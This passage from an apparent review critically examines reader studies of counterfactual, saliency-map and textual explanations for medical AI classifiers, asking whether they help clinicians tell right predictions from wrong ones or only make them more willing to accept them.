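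| Condition | "I understand how the AI system made the above assessment" | Changes relate to cardiomegaly | Looks like a chest X-ray | Looks like the same patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.14 | – | – | – |
| Saliency map | 3.31 | – | – | – |
| CycleGAN video | 3.24 | 2.83 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
| Counterfactual video | 3.72 | 3.46 | 4.24 | 4.14 |

The counterfactual raised stated understanding by 0.58 points over no explanation (p = 0.018). Its lead of 0.41 over the saliency map was not significant. Some of the rise could come from looking at the same X-ray again, because residents always saw the AI's decision without an explanation first. But the map and the CycleGAN video were also shown after that first look, and they raised ratings by only 0.17 and 0.10. A bigger problem is that the analysis treats 288 ratings as if they came from 288 people. It ignores how much the counterfactual's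 benefit varied between residents, so the p-value is a poor guide to how other radiologists would respond.

After each X-ray, the residents also picked the explanation that had helped them most in understanding the AI's assessment, and 57% of responses named the counterfactual. (A table in the paper gives 0.24 for the same measure. That appears to be the average over all four conditions, and 57% fits the reported test statistic much better.)

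The residents explained each rating in a few words, and these comments are more informative than the averages. When the screen showed no explanation, residents complained in 30 of the 72 responses that they had nothing to go on. In another 23, they said they understood the decision anyway, because the answer was correct or because the AI presumably reasoned as they did. One resident wrote "I agree, it is small and normal". Another assumed, without having seen any evidence for it, that the AI was comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest, which is how radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged.

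So almost a third of the responses in that condition attributed understanding to agreement or to an assumption about the AI. The same reasoning could raise the ratings of a video. One resident wrote of the counterfactual that "the AI looking at the borders makes sense". The video may have shown the resident something about the classifier, or it may have matched what they already believed. They probably read it correctly, since Singla and colleagues measured the heart in a large set of counterfactuals and found that it grew relative to the chest when the target was disease and shrank when the target was health. But a resident who learned this from the video and one who merely agreed with the diagnosis could both have answered 4.

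Residents gave the CycleGAN videos the highest marks for realism, but in 23 responses they commented that the changes were imperceptible, and an image that hardly differs from the original will look very realistic. Consistent with this, the team's own checks for cardiomegaly found that the CycleGAN images reversed the classifier's decision only 43% of the time, against 91% for the counterfactuals.

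Other comments are harder to interpret. Seventeen responses to the counterfactual video mentioned changes in brightness or density unrelated to heart size. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to use these as a shortcut. But the CycleGAN videos drew the same number of such comments, and the CycleGAN does not use the classifier. Both generators may have learned a difference in how hospitals image patients with large hearts, whether or not the classifier uses it. The residents who reported these changes could not tell where they came from.

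### Whether doctors recognise the disease

In their 2025 study of retinal images, Ilanchezian and colleagues gave ophthalmologists a grading task instead of asking for their opinions. Five ophthalmologists, one of them an author, graded 40 images as healthy or as showing diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) serious enough to refer. Twenty images were real and 20 were counterfactuals, half with disease added to a healthy eye and half with disease removed. The ophthalmologists graded 81% of the real images and 78% of the counterfactuals correctly.

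A counterfactual counted as correctly graded when the specialist's grade matched the diagnosis the team had steered the image towards. The result therefore shows that, to a specialist, the added lesions usually look like disease and the cleaned-up eyes usually look healthy. This is an improvement on an older method, which tended to hide lesions under artificial blood vessels.

The study provides little evidence about whether the images would improve anyone's judgement of the AI. The ophthalmologists saw no predictions, so they had none to accept or reject. The team had also discarded every photograph that the classifier got wrong, so the study contains no counterfactual for a mistaken prediction.

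The comparison between real and generated images is also less precise than the two percentages suggest. The odds of a correct grade on a counterfactual were 0.83 times the odds on a real image, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.65. If accuracy on real images is 81%, that interval corresponds to about 64% to 88% on counterfactuals, so the data can't rule out a drop of 15 points. Ilanchezian and colleagues take the lack of a significant difference as a sign that the changes are clinically meaningful, but to show equivalence they would have to state in advance how large a drop would matter and then rule it out.

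The choice of images favors the counterfactuals in one way and the real images in another. More than half of the participants in an earlier test had mistaken each of the 20 counterfactuals for a real image, so these were among the method's most convincing. But the real set included three advanced cases, which are easier to grade, and the generator rarely produces disease that severe.

In an earlier study, *CheXplaining in Style*, Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) asked radiologists a similar but looser question about chest X-rays. They looked for the directions in an image generator's latent space that most changed a classifier's score. An unreported number of radiologists at a university hospital listed the signs they look for in cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). The team then altered ten X-rays that the classifier had labeled healthy, using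 the three most influential directions for each disease. The radiologists checked which of the listed signs had appeared and found most of the main ones.

A list of signs drawn up beforehand is good for confirming expected changes, but it can't record an unexpected one, which might be the best reason to doubt a prediction. In one of the published examples, the step from a healthy heart to an enlarged one added a pacemaker. Atad and colleagues count this as a relevant indicator because the model has learned to associate pacemakers with heart disease. A radiologist might see it as a warning that the classifier will report an enlarged heart in anyone who has the device. People with either view could tick "clinically relevant", even though the image would make one trust the classifier more and the other trust it less.

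### Faults that experts notice

Experts are useful in these studies partly because they see errors that software misses. In the retinal study, ophthalmologists tried to pick the generated image out of three cross-sectional scans. When the generated scan showed a diseased retina altered to look healthy, they found it 66.7% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. The generator had filled in the cavities left by the disease but had not restored the retina to its normal thickness.

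Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024) ran into a similar problem with heart MRI scans in *MiMICRI*. Their tool explains a classifier that predicts high blood pressure. The user chooses a part of the heart, such as the muscular wall of the left ventricle, and the tool replaces it with the same part from another patient's scan. It then reruns the classifier to show whether the prediction changes. The team discussed the tool with a paediatric cardiologist and a data scientist in three online meetings of about an hour each.

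Both experts found the tool easier to interpret than many existing methods. The data scientist said that it required less technical knowledge than saliency methods, and the cardiologist wanted to try particular combinations, such as a small left ventricle with an enlarged right one. But the cardiologist considered some of the composite hearts impossible, including one whose right ventricle had a double wall. The team had already run a sample of composites through a program that identifies the parts of the heart, and it had identified them without difficulty.

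One result shows that an interview can establish little about the model itself. Replacing only the wall of the left ventricle with another patient's did not change the classifier's prediction in any of 3,318 composites, even though doctors expect high blood pressure to thicken that wall. Replacing only the cavity inside the wall changed about 16% of predictions. The cardiologist attributed the difference to the method, since the wall and the cavity share a boundary and cannot change separately. The team agreed and advised against treating the result as a medical finding.

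They may be right, or the classifier may make little use of the wall. It separated patients with and without high blood pressure rather poorly, with an area under the curve of 0.65 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, swapping the wall together with the right ventricle changed more predictions than swapping the right ventricle alone (23% against 15%). A software fault is also possible. The tool copies pixels outwards from the centre of the chosen part, and the wall is a ring in cross-section, so its centre lies in the cavity. If the copying stopped there, the tool would have changed nothing. An expert who already believes that the wall matters will naturally blame the explanation, but only further tests on the classifier and the code could show whether that is justified.

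### Trust among people without medical training

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) analysed data from a larger sample of 118 people recruited online, only eight of whom reported any experience in health care. Each person saw one kind of explanation for a pneumonia classifier, either counterfactual X-rays or saliency maps made with LIME or LRP. LIME highlights whole patches of the image, while LRP scores individual pixels. No group worked without an explanation, so the study can rank the three displays but cannot show whether any of them raised trust compared with no explanation.

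Participants went through 12 X-rays, half of which the classifier had classified correctly. A slider let them blend the original into the explanation. For each X-ray, they gave their own diagnosis, guessed the classifier's output, and then saw what it was. The team asked for participants' own diagnoses because people in a ten-person pilot had often projected their own reasoning onto the AI, much as some of the radiology residents did.

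The counterfactual group guessed the classifier's answers better than the other two groups did, by about one and a half standard deviations. Some of that lead may have come from the slider itself, since one that clears the lungs reveals that the classifier said "pneumonia". The group's descriptions of the classifier's reasoning are better evidence that they had learned something. Afterwards, participants described what they thought the classifier relied on, and raters gave credit for mentioning opacity, the cloudiness that pneumonia produces in the lungs. The counterfactual group scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than the LRP group and 0.66 higher than the LIME group. People who had seen maps often named organs or regions instead, such as the abdomen or the armpits.

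Participants rated their trust in the system on two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the AI system". Trust was 0.58 standard deviations higher with counterfactuals than with LRP, but not significantly higher than with LIME. The paper gives a *t* value of 0.29 and a *p* value of 0.07 for the comparison with LIME, which can't both be right, so it is unclear how close the two groups were. Mertes and colleagues note that the LIME group trusted the system about as much as the counterfactual group while understanding it less, and they suspect that this trust was unjustified.

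The same doubt applies to the counterfactual group. The classifier was equally accurate for everyone, so the differences in trust must have come from the displays. People who had worked out that the classifier looks for cloudiness understood it better. But they had no independent way of knowing whether a particular cloudy patch was pneumonia, and the classifier was wrong on half of the X-rays they saw, so understanding it better gave them no good reason to rely on it more. The counterfactual group also felt more confident than the other groups that they could detect pneumonia with such explanations in future, but the study reports no test of whether they could.

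The team may have added to the explanations' appeal by training their generator to change each image until the classifier was certain of the opposite answer. They did this to make the differences obvious to people who do not know what to look for, and they warn that experts may find the results exaggerated.

### Whether computed scores can replace opinions

Because human studies are slow, many developers instead report automatic scores, such as how few features a counterfactual changes or how close it stays to real data. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of these scores with the opinions of 167 lay people. The counterfactuals were altered rows of a table rather than images. For example, changing three of a patient's 13 measurements might switch the prediction from heart disease to no heart disease.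 The other two datasets covered edible mushrooms and obesity levels.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating (0.31). This score measures how much closer the altered case lies to real examples of its new class than to examples of any other class, not how much people trust the explanation. The other six scores had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value. Some scores correlated more strongly with ratings within single datasets, but people's preferences differed between datasets. For mushrooms, people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, they gave higher ratings to counterfactuals that altered more of the features important to the model. For heart disease, the only medical diagnosis among the three, no score correlated significantly with any rating.

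Combining the scores did not help much. The team trained several kinds of statistical model to predict the ratings from every possible set of scores, and on average even the best kind did worse than guessing the mean rating. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations. Weaker ones may exist, but they would not justify using a score in place of people. It is unknown whether the finding carries over to clinicians and medical images. In the cardiomegaly study, the CycleGAN scored higher than the counterfactual method on a standard measure of image realism, and the residents also ranked it higher, but the study compared only those two methods.

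The study by Liedeker and colleagues also casts doubt on participants' opinions of the explanations. Participants answered five questions about each case: whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers were so closely correlated that a single factor accounted for 74% of their variation. The researchers therefore treated all five as measures of the explanation's perceived quality and averaged them, although the first question is about the prediction. Believing a prediction may incline people to like its explanation, or the reverse. If either is true, a high rating for an explanation partly reflects acceptance of the prediction.

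### What clinicians report about trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of many kinds of explanation, most of them not counterfactual. The reviewers' search, which ended in March 2023, found 778 papers to screen, but only ten measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five found that explanations raised trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. The reviewers judged all ten to have at least a moderate risk of bias.

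The five-to-three count means little because the studies differ so much. One had two physicians, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. The largest surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use them, but general enthusiasm for AI could produce both opinions.

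Studies in the review also suggest that stated confidence is a poor guide to performance. Among 13 radiologists reading knee images, confidence was not associated with accuracy. In a study of 223 physicians, marks on the X-ray made emergency and internal medicine doctors more accurate without changing how confident they felt, so a study that asked only about confidence would have missed the benefit.

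Ratings are still worth collecting before a larger trial. They can establish that clinicians see what has changed in an image, that the image has no obvious anatomical errors, and that people would be willing to use the display. But an average rating cannot show whether an explanation helps clinicians tell correct AI diagnoses from incorrect ones or only changes how readily they accept them.

In one of the ten studies in the review, published in 2023, Naiseh and colleagues gave 41 physicians and pharmacists AI recommendations about chemotherapy prescriptions, either without an explanation or with one of four kinds, including counterfactuals. The patient data were in tables, not images. Participants found the counterfactual and example-based explanations the easiest to understand. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, participants were also more inclined to accept recommendations that came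 with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations.

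## Reader studies of counterfactuals with right and wrong AI predictions

Among reader studies of altered medical images, the one Cohen and colleagues ran in 2021 on their Latent Shift videos seems to come closest to separating informing clinicians from persuading them. They knew which of the classifier's predictions were wrong, and they reported radiologists' confidence in right and wrong predictions separately. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short summary of the same experiment, adds results for individual findings.

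### Two radiologists and 240 X-rays

Two radiologists took part, one with two years of experience and one with twelve. Each read 240 chest X-rays in which the classifier had reported one of six findings: a mass, atelectasis, cardiomegaly, pleural effusion, pneumothorax or lung opacity (a pale area where the lung should look dark). The team chose 40 X-rays for each finding, 20 that the classifier had got right and 20 it had got wrong. The wrong predictions were all false positives, meaning that the score was above the reporting threshold but the X-ray was labelled as not having the finding. The study therefore cannot show how the videos affect trust when the classifier misses a finding.

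The radiologists saw each X-ray twice, once with three saliency maps computed from the classifier's gradients and once with the looping counterfactual video next to a still map of the pixels that changed. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the model's prediction and whether the model used the correct feature. They never rated a prediction without an explanation, and nobody asked them to accept or reject the predictions.

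With a perfect explanation, radiologists would rate their confidence at 5 for every right prediction and 1 for every wrong one. Compared with the saliency maps, the videos raised average confidence by 0.15 points for right predictions (standard deviation 0.95, p = 0.01) and by 0.04 points for wrong ones (standard deviation 1.06, p = 0.57). Cohen and colleagues concluded that the videos increased radiologists' confidence in right predictions, with only a small increase for wrong ones.

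### Why the two p-values do not settle it

An information effect would appear as a difference between these two increases, which is 0.11 points on a five-point scale (0.15 − 0.04). Neither p-value tests that difference, so the fact that only one increase is statistically significant does not establish an information effect.

Each average comes from 240 ratings, because two radiologists rated 120 X-rays of each kind. If all the ratings are independent, the standard error of the gap is

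$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95^2}{240} + \frac{1.06^2}{240}} \approx 0.09$$

and its 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.29. The data are therefore compatible with a useful gain in discrimination, with no gain, and with a slight loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.11, a study with equally variable ratings would need about 1,300 of them for right predictions and as many for wrong ones.

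Even that interval is probably too narrow, because two radiologists looking at the same X-ray will tend to change their ratings in the same direction, so 240 ratings carry less information than 240 independent ones. Generalising to other radiologists is harder still, because the interval would have to treat each participant as one observation, and with two observations the standard error is multiplied by 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96. The radiologists could also see which display they were rating, and the more experienced one has the same initials as a co-author of the paper. Enthusiasm for the new method could have raised the ratings, though probably for right and wrong predictions alike.

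The study also had no condition in which radiologists saw the prediction alone, so it can't show whether the videos raised their confidence or the saliency maps lowered it. One radiologist wrote that the pixels highlighted by one of the three saliency methods seemed to be "all over the place". If the maps made the radiologists less confident than they would have been with the prediction alone, their confidence would have been higher with the videos than with the maps even if the videos had no effect.

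Cohen and colleagues had expected lower scores for false positives and wrote that the findings "raise concerns in overconfidence". They also suggested that some of the labels might be wrong, which would mean the classifier was right about a few supposed false positives. One radiologist's comments give a possible example. This reader did not count a resolved pneumothorax as a pneumothorax, but whoever labelled the X-rays may have used a different definition.

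Wrong labels would make any real effect look smaller. If a fifth of the supposed false positives were in fact correct, and all the other labels were sound, the true gap would be about 0.14 instead of 0.11. But the interval would widen by the same factor, to between −0.09 and 0.36. It would still include zero, so the result would still not be evidence of an effect.

### Ports, chest tubes and missed masses

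The 2023 summary describes Mass and Atelectasis as the most promising of the six findings. In both, confidence rose for right predictions and fell for wrong ones. The table compares them with the overall result. Its last row shows the results for the other four findings, calculated by removing these two from the published averages. The intervals assume that ratings varied as much within each finding as overall.

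| Findings | Change for right predictions | Change for wrong predictions | Gap | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | +0.15 | +0.04 | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 | 0.40 | −0.04 to 0.84 |
| Atelectasis | +0.23 | −0.03 | 0.26 | −0.18 to 0.70 |
| The other four | about +0.1 | about +0.1 | about 0 | −0.22 to 0.22 |

In the other four findings, the videos raised confidence by about a tenth of a point whether the classifier was right or wrong, as an explanation that only persuades would. This does not establish that counterfactuals inform for masses and atelectasis and persuade for everything else, because with 40 ratings of each kind per finding, some gaps will be large by chance. If the true gap were 0.11 for all six findings, the largest observed gap would average about 0.40 and the second largest about 0.25, close to the actual values of 0.40 and 0.26.

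The videos might, however, help radiologists spot false positives for masses. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device that surgeons implant under the skin for giving drugs or drawing blood, for a mass. In those cases, the video showed the port shrinking. A radiologist recognises a port immediately and can therefore tell that the prediction is wrong. This error is much easier to spot than one caused by a rib crossing a blood vessel, where the part of the image that fades may look like disease.

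The summary doesn't report how many false positives involved ports or how the radiologists rated them. An average fall of 0.15 across 40 ratings totals six points, so three X-rays with ports would account for all of it if each radiologist rated each one a point lower. A benefit from such cases would be real, but it would depend on how often the classifier makes errors that look absurd to a radiologist.

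The chest tube is a less straightforward example. The radiologist who became sure that the model sometimes reported pneumothorax because of the tube also wrote that the model did poorly on pneumothorax under both displays, and did not say which display had revealed its reliance on the tube. Cohen and colleagues think that the classifier's 224 by 224 pixel input images were too coarse to show the fine signs of pneumothorax at the edge of the lung. Knowing about the tube is also less useful than spotting a port, because a patient with a tube may still have air around the lung. The classifier can therefore be right for a bad reason, and a radiologist who lowers their confidence in every pneumothorax prediction when a tube is visible will do so for some correct predictions.

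The other radiologist described a similar problem with masses. In at least two X-rays, the classifier correctly reported a mass but seemed to have missed some large, plainly visible ones. A radiologist who notices this has learned something true about the classifier and has good reason to trust it less. But because the prediction matches the label, the study counts any loss of confidence in it as a failure of the explanation.

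This radiologist also noticed that the model often seemed to focus on the edges of an abnormality, or on everything else, such as the opposite lung, and suggested that this might be a different "interpretation" style. That may be right for the edges of a lesion, which can be informative, but a focus on the opposite lung may equally be an error. The radiologist's suggestion shows how an expert can see an odd explanation and still give the model the benefit of the doubt. The radiologist also found the videos more intuitive and said that, for most findings, they increased confidence that the model was focusing on the right feature.

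### Later studies of altered images

No larger reader study of altered medical images with known right and wrong predictions appears to have come out by October 2026. In the most thorough recent search, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to November 2025 and included 51 studies of how clinicians evaluate explanations of medical images. Only five used counterfactuals, and the largest of these was *GANterfactual*, whose participants were nearly all lay people.

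Six of the 51 studies explicitly tested what the review calls safety, which includes whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of the six had favourable results, and the review classes the explanations in one of those two as counterfactual. But it describes both as strategies designed to reduce overreliance ("frictional AI" and contrasting "judicial" explanations), so the favourable result is little evidence that a video of a shrinking mass would have the same effect.

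Developers still publish new methods faster than anyone tests them. In September 2026, Kelly and colleagues introduced a method but left for future work whether clinicians find its images useful for auditing models. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) already cited a survey in which fewer than a third of papers on counterfactuals included any test with users, and about 7% compared competing methods.

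Delaney and colleagues also asked people to make their own counterfactuals for handwritten digits and doodles that an AI had misclassified. Many algorithms look for the smallest change that would alter the answer, but people made larger changes that brought the image closer to a typical example of the other class. This suggests that people might find small changes near a classifier's threshold unnatural as explanations. Radiologists might prefer larger changes too, but a picture of a typical healthy lung would reflect the image generator more and the particular features behind the prediction less. Nobody has tested which kind of picture helps radiologists recognise errors.

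### Therapists judging stroke patients' movements

Evidence from images is so limited that experiments on other tasks have to fill some of the gap. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023), Lee and Chew asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to watch videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth as if to drink. The therapists had treated stroke patients for nearly 13 years on average, and the laypeople were students. Participants judged how fully the patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for instance by leaning back.

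A motion sensor had recorded the patients' joint positions, and a small neural network used measurements such as elbow flexion to predict a therapist's scores. One display showed the network's prediction with a chart of the three most important measurements, comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The other added a written counterfactual stating how much particular measurements would have to change for the network to give a different score. Everyone used both displays, giving a first answer for each case after watching the video and a final answer after seeing the AI's output. With each display, the AI was right in three cases and wrong in five.

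Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced overreliance on wrong outputs by 21% compared with the chart alone. But that figure is the net change in correct decisions, 29 out of 136, which is 39 more rejections of wrong outputs minus ten more rejections of right ones. The table uses a different denominator for each count because there were more wrong outputs than right ones.

| Participants | Drop in wrong outputs accepted | Drop in right outputs accepted | Net gain in correct decisions |
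|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31%) | 6 of 21 (29%) | 5 of 56 (9%) |
| Laypeople | 28 of 50 (56%) | 4 of 30 (13%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 39 of 85 (46%) | 10 of 51 (20%) | 29 of 136 (21%) |

For the therapists, acceptance fell by almost the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. On these figures, counterfactuals made them more sceptical but hardly more discerning, the reverse of persuasion. They still made more correct decisions, because the AI was wrong in five cases out of eight. If the AI had been right in 80% of cases, the same change in behaviour would have cost the therapists about 17 percentage points of accuracy. Laypeople would have come out about even. In Lee and Chew's own tests, the network did far better than three out of eight, with F1 scores of 93 out of 100 for completing the movement and 79 for compensation. (The F1 score is a measure of accuracy that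 balances false alarms against misses.)

The benefit of counterfactuals looks smaller when measured as the change from participants' first answers. When the AI was wrong, seeing its output with the chart lowered therapists' F1 score by 8.6 points, compared with 2.8 points when the display included counterfactuals. For laypeople, the drops were 18.0 and 14.0 points. Counterfactuals therefore reduced the drop by about six points for therapists and four for laypeople. Final decisions on wrong outputs differed more between the two displays, by 31 and 56 percentage points respectively.

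An F1 score isn't a simple percentage, so the two sets of figures need not agree exactly, but a mismatch this large needs explaining. Most likely, participants were already doing better in the counterfactual condition before they saw any AI output, perhaps because its cases were easier. If so, most of the 21% isn't due to the counterfactuals.

Changes from the therapists' first answers are probably the fairer comparison, and they favor counterfactuals more. With counterfactuals, the therapists' performance fell less when the AI was wrong and also improved when it was right, though the improvement was only borderline significant (p < 0.1). This would fit counterfactuals informing the therapists modestly. But the result comes from seven people making 21 decisions on right outputs and 35 on wrong ones, and the counts of final decisions point instead to a general loss of trust in the AI.

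Participants' stated trust fell from about 74 out of 100 with the chart to 45 with the counterfactuals. Lee and Chew note that 45 is closer to the AI's actual success rate of 37.5% and take this as a sign that counterfactuals may help people estimate a model's accuracy. But participants also found the counterfactual display less useful and more frustrating, and one therapist said it "could be more confusing". Irritation with a display would lower trust in a good model as well as in a bad one, and a score of 45 would have been much too low for a model that was right 80% of the time.

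Decisions also took longer with the counterfactuals, 75 seconds on average instead of 57. Lee and Chew had hoped for something like this, because they saw the counterfactual as a cognitive forcing function, an interface feature that makes people stop and think before they accept advice. But if the benefit comes from the extra time, any text of similar length might work as well, and the experiment had no placebo explanation to test that.

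How much of this applies to image diagnosis is debatable. In both tasks, a trained clinician makes a visual judgement and then decides whether to let an AI change it. But a therapist who reads that the elbow would have to bend less can check the elbow in the video. The network's inputs are quantities that therapists already use, so the explanation needs no image generator and cannot gain credibility from a realistic picture. The therapist also knows the patient's condition and is judging how well the patient moves, whereas a radiologist may have to decide whether a faint shadow is a disease. The study is therefore more informative about how people react to being told what would change an AI's answer than to being shown it. The fall in trust may be a result of using text, since Lee and Chew note that visual versions might be easier to understand.

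### Insulin advice that was sometimes wrong

Explanations in words can persuade too. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine having it and to choose between a higher and a lower dose of insulin than usual. A fictional AI system advised them based on factors such as planned exercise, sleep and temperature. One group saw only the advice. A second also saw a contrastive rule, which gave the reason for the advice and the condition under which the system would have advised differently. A third saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which different advice had.

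Participants completed 18 practice trials, learning after each decision whether they had chosen correctly. The advice was right in 12 of these trials. They then made 30 more decisions with advice and explanations. The system's rules were close to the true ones but had some thresholds wrong. For example, planned exercise of more than 17 minutes called for a lower dose, but the system applied this rule only above 20 minutes. Someone who had worked out the true threshold could have used the contrastive rule to catch the mistake.

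People in both explanation groups seemed to follow the advice more than those without explanations, even when it was wrong, but neither group made measurably more correct decisions. Because they were choosing between two doses, this means the extra bad advice they accepted cancelled out the extra good advice. With 45 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a small improvement, but its results look much more like persuasion than information.

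In a separate experiment with another 45 people, the contrastive rules slightly improved participants' understanding of the system. This apparently did not help people recognise the system's errors, as Chen and colleagues' analysis would predict for people with no medical knowledge to combine with the explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that both kinds of explanation dealt only with the decision at hand and left out the underlying reasons. A doctor who knew how exercise affects blood sugar might have done better with the same rules. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves instead of computing them from a model, so the explanations were clearer and more accurate about the system than many real ones would be.

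### When people hand the decision to the model

A more recent experiment found greater reliance on AI with one form of counterfactual but not with another. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), 236 people recruited online estimated the prices of Dutch houses with a model's help. The study compared no explanation, scores for the importance of each feature, a point counterfactual and an interval counterfactual. A point counterfactual describes one altered version of the house that the model would value at 50,000 less. An interval counterfactual gives a range of values for each feature, such as the size of the garden.

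Participants first estimated 20 house prices while seeing the model's prediction and their assigned explanation, and learned the true price after each estimate. In the next 20 trials, they guessed both the price and the model's prediction. In the last 30, they saw only the details of each house and chose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate its price. Larger errors reduced their chance of winning a gift card.

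When participants could see all ten features of a house, the interval group left the estimate to the AI significantly more often than the group that had seen no explanations. Point counterfactuals and importance scores had no significant effect. In half of the trials, the researchers hid three of the features. All four groups then chose the AI more than half the time, and the explanations made no significant difference, apparently because lacking information was reason enough to delegate.

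The extra reliance may have improved participants' scores. People in all groups tended to make larger errors on the houses they priced themselves than on those they left to the AI. The comparison is imperfect because people chose which houses to price. Still, the model explained about three-quarters of the variation in prices, and few amateurs are likely to do better.

But relying more on the AI can improve results on average even if people are no better at judging when to rely on it. In the last block, participants saw neither the model's prediction nor an explanation, so they could only decide how good they thought the AI was in general and guess which houses it might estimate badly. The design is therefore much better suited to detecting a change in people's general willingness to use the AI than a change in how well they judge when to use it. The interval group also did not become significantly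 better at predicting the model's output, which would have been a sign that they knew where it was likely to fail. In the first block, their estimates were more accurate than those of the group without explanations, but did not differ significantly from those of the other explanation groups.

Everyone in the experiment worked with the same model, so the results can't show whether the interval explanations would also have led people to hand decisions to a much worse one. If so, the added trust was unwarranted, even if it helped them here. Röber and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a study would have to vary the model's accuracy to test it.

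## Randomised and controlled studies of other explanations in diagnosis

Far more clinicians have taken part in studies of saliency maps, example images and written explanations than in studies of counterfactuals. In several studies of these other explanations, researchers controlled when the AI was wrong. Like the video of a shrinking mass, each of these explanations may draw the eye to one spot, offer a picture to compare with the patient's, or give the clinician a reason to accept the prediction.

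### Marked regions and quick agreement

In a study run in 2022 and published in 2024, 220 physicians in the United States each read eight chest X-rays online with advice they believed came from an AI system. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. A panel of radiologists had actually written the advice for an earlier study. Each physician received correct advice in six cases and wrong advice in two, chosen at random. They examined each X-ray before seeing the advice, then accepted, edited or rejected it. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis, while the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's.

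When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with example images, a significant difference. When the advice was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with example images, which was not a significant difference. The same X-rays came with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so differences in case difficulty cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

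The researchers concluded that boxes made physicians quicker to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Their measure divides agreement with the advice by the seconds spent considering it, and boxes raised it by almost the same amount for right advice (1.37) and wrong advice (1.32). This looks like persuasion, but much of the effect may be faster decisions rather than more frequent agreement, since a box takes less time to read than a second X-ray. With wrong advice, physicians who saw boxes decided about four seconds sooner, while their accuracy was only 2.5 points lower.

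The study also reports a significant interaction between the type of explanation and whether the advice was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the outcome was whether people accepted the advice, so a similar interaction measured how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. Here the outcome was accuracy, so the interaction detects the pattern that an explanation that only persuades would produce, which is higher accuracy when the advice is right and lower accuracy when it is wrong.

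The published counts allow a rough estimate of both effects if we count every correct diagnosis after right advice, and every incorrect diagnosis after wrong advice, as accepting the advice. With example images, d′ is about 0.41 and *c* about −0.85; with boxes, d′ is 0.74 and *c* is −1.09. Compared with example images, boxes seem to have made physicians more willing to accept advice and somewhat better at judging it. However, the gain in d′ is only about twice its standard error, even assuming all decisions are independent, and the calculation pools physicians whose thresholds probably differed.

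Three radiologists had drawn the boxes and chosen the example images. There was no model for physicians to learn about, so any such gain came from the patient's anatomy. Boxes helped most with a rib fracture and a hiatus hernia. With a box, 64% of physicians diagnosed the fracture correctly, compared with 46% with an example image. For the hernia, the figures were 97% and 80%. A counterfactual video could help in the same way by drawing attention to the right place.

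One of the eight X-rays was normal, and the wrong advice for it was a diagnosis of pneumonia. This is the closest the experiment comes to the false positives that are difficult for counterfactuals. Of the 28 physicians who saw an example of pneumonia, 11 still called the X-ray normal, compared with 6 of the 28 who saw a box on the patient's own lung. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, but a box on a healthy lung gives the reader somewhere to look for pneumonia, and a counterfactual would do the same.

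No group saw the advice without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the boxes helped participants or the example images hindered them. An earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared marked X-rays with unmarked ones. But its participants received only correct advice, so it could not show whether the marks would have made incorrect advice more convincing.

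The 220 physicians reported similar confidence and found the advice about equally useful with both displays, although they behaved differently.

### Saliency maps from a biased model

A saliency map computed from a model might expose a flaw in it, which boxes drawn by radiologists cannot do. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 clinicians who treat hospital patients. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from models the team had deliberately biased, for example to report pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw saliency maps, which for the biased models could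 highlight regions irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without maps and by 9.1 with them. Adding maps to the biased models therefore reduced the loss by about two points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2).

Accuracy was slightly higher with maps in both cases, so this is not a pattern of persuasion. But the maps informed clinicians less than hoped, since most of the harm remained even though the maps contained a visible sign that something was wrong with the model.

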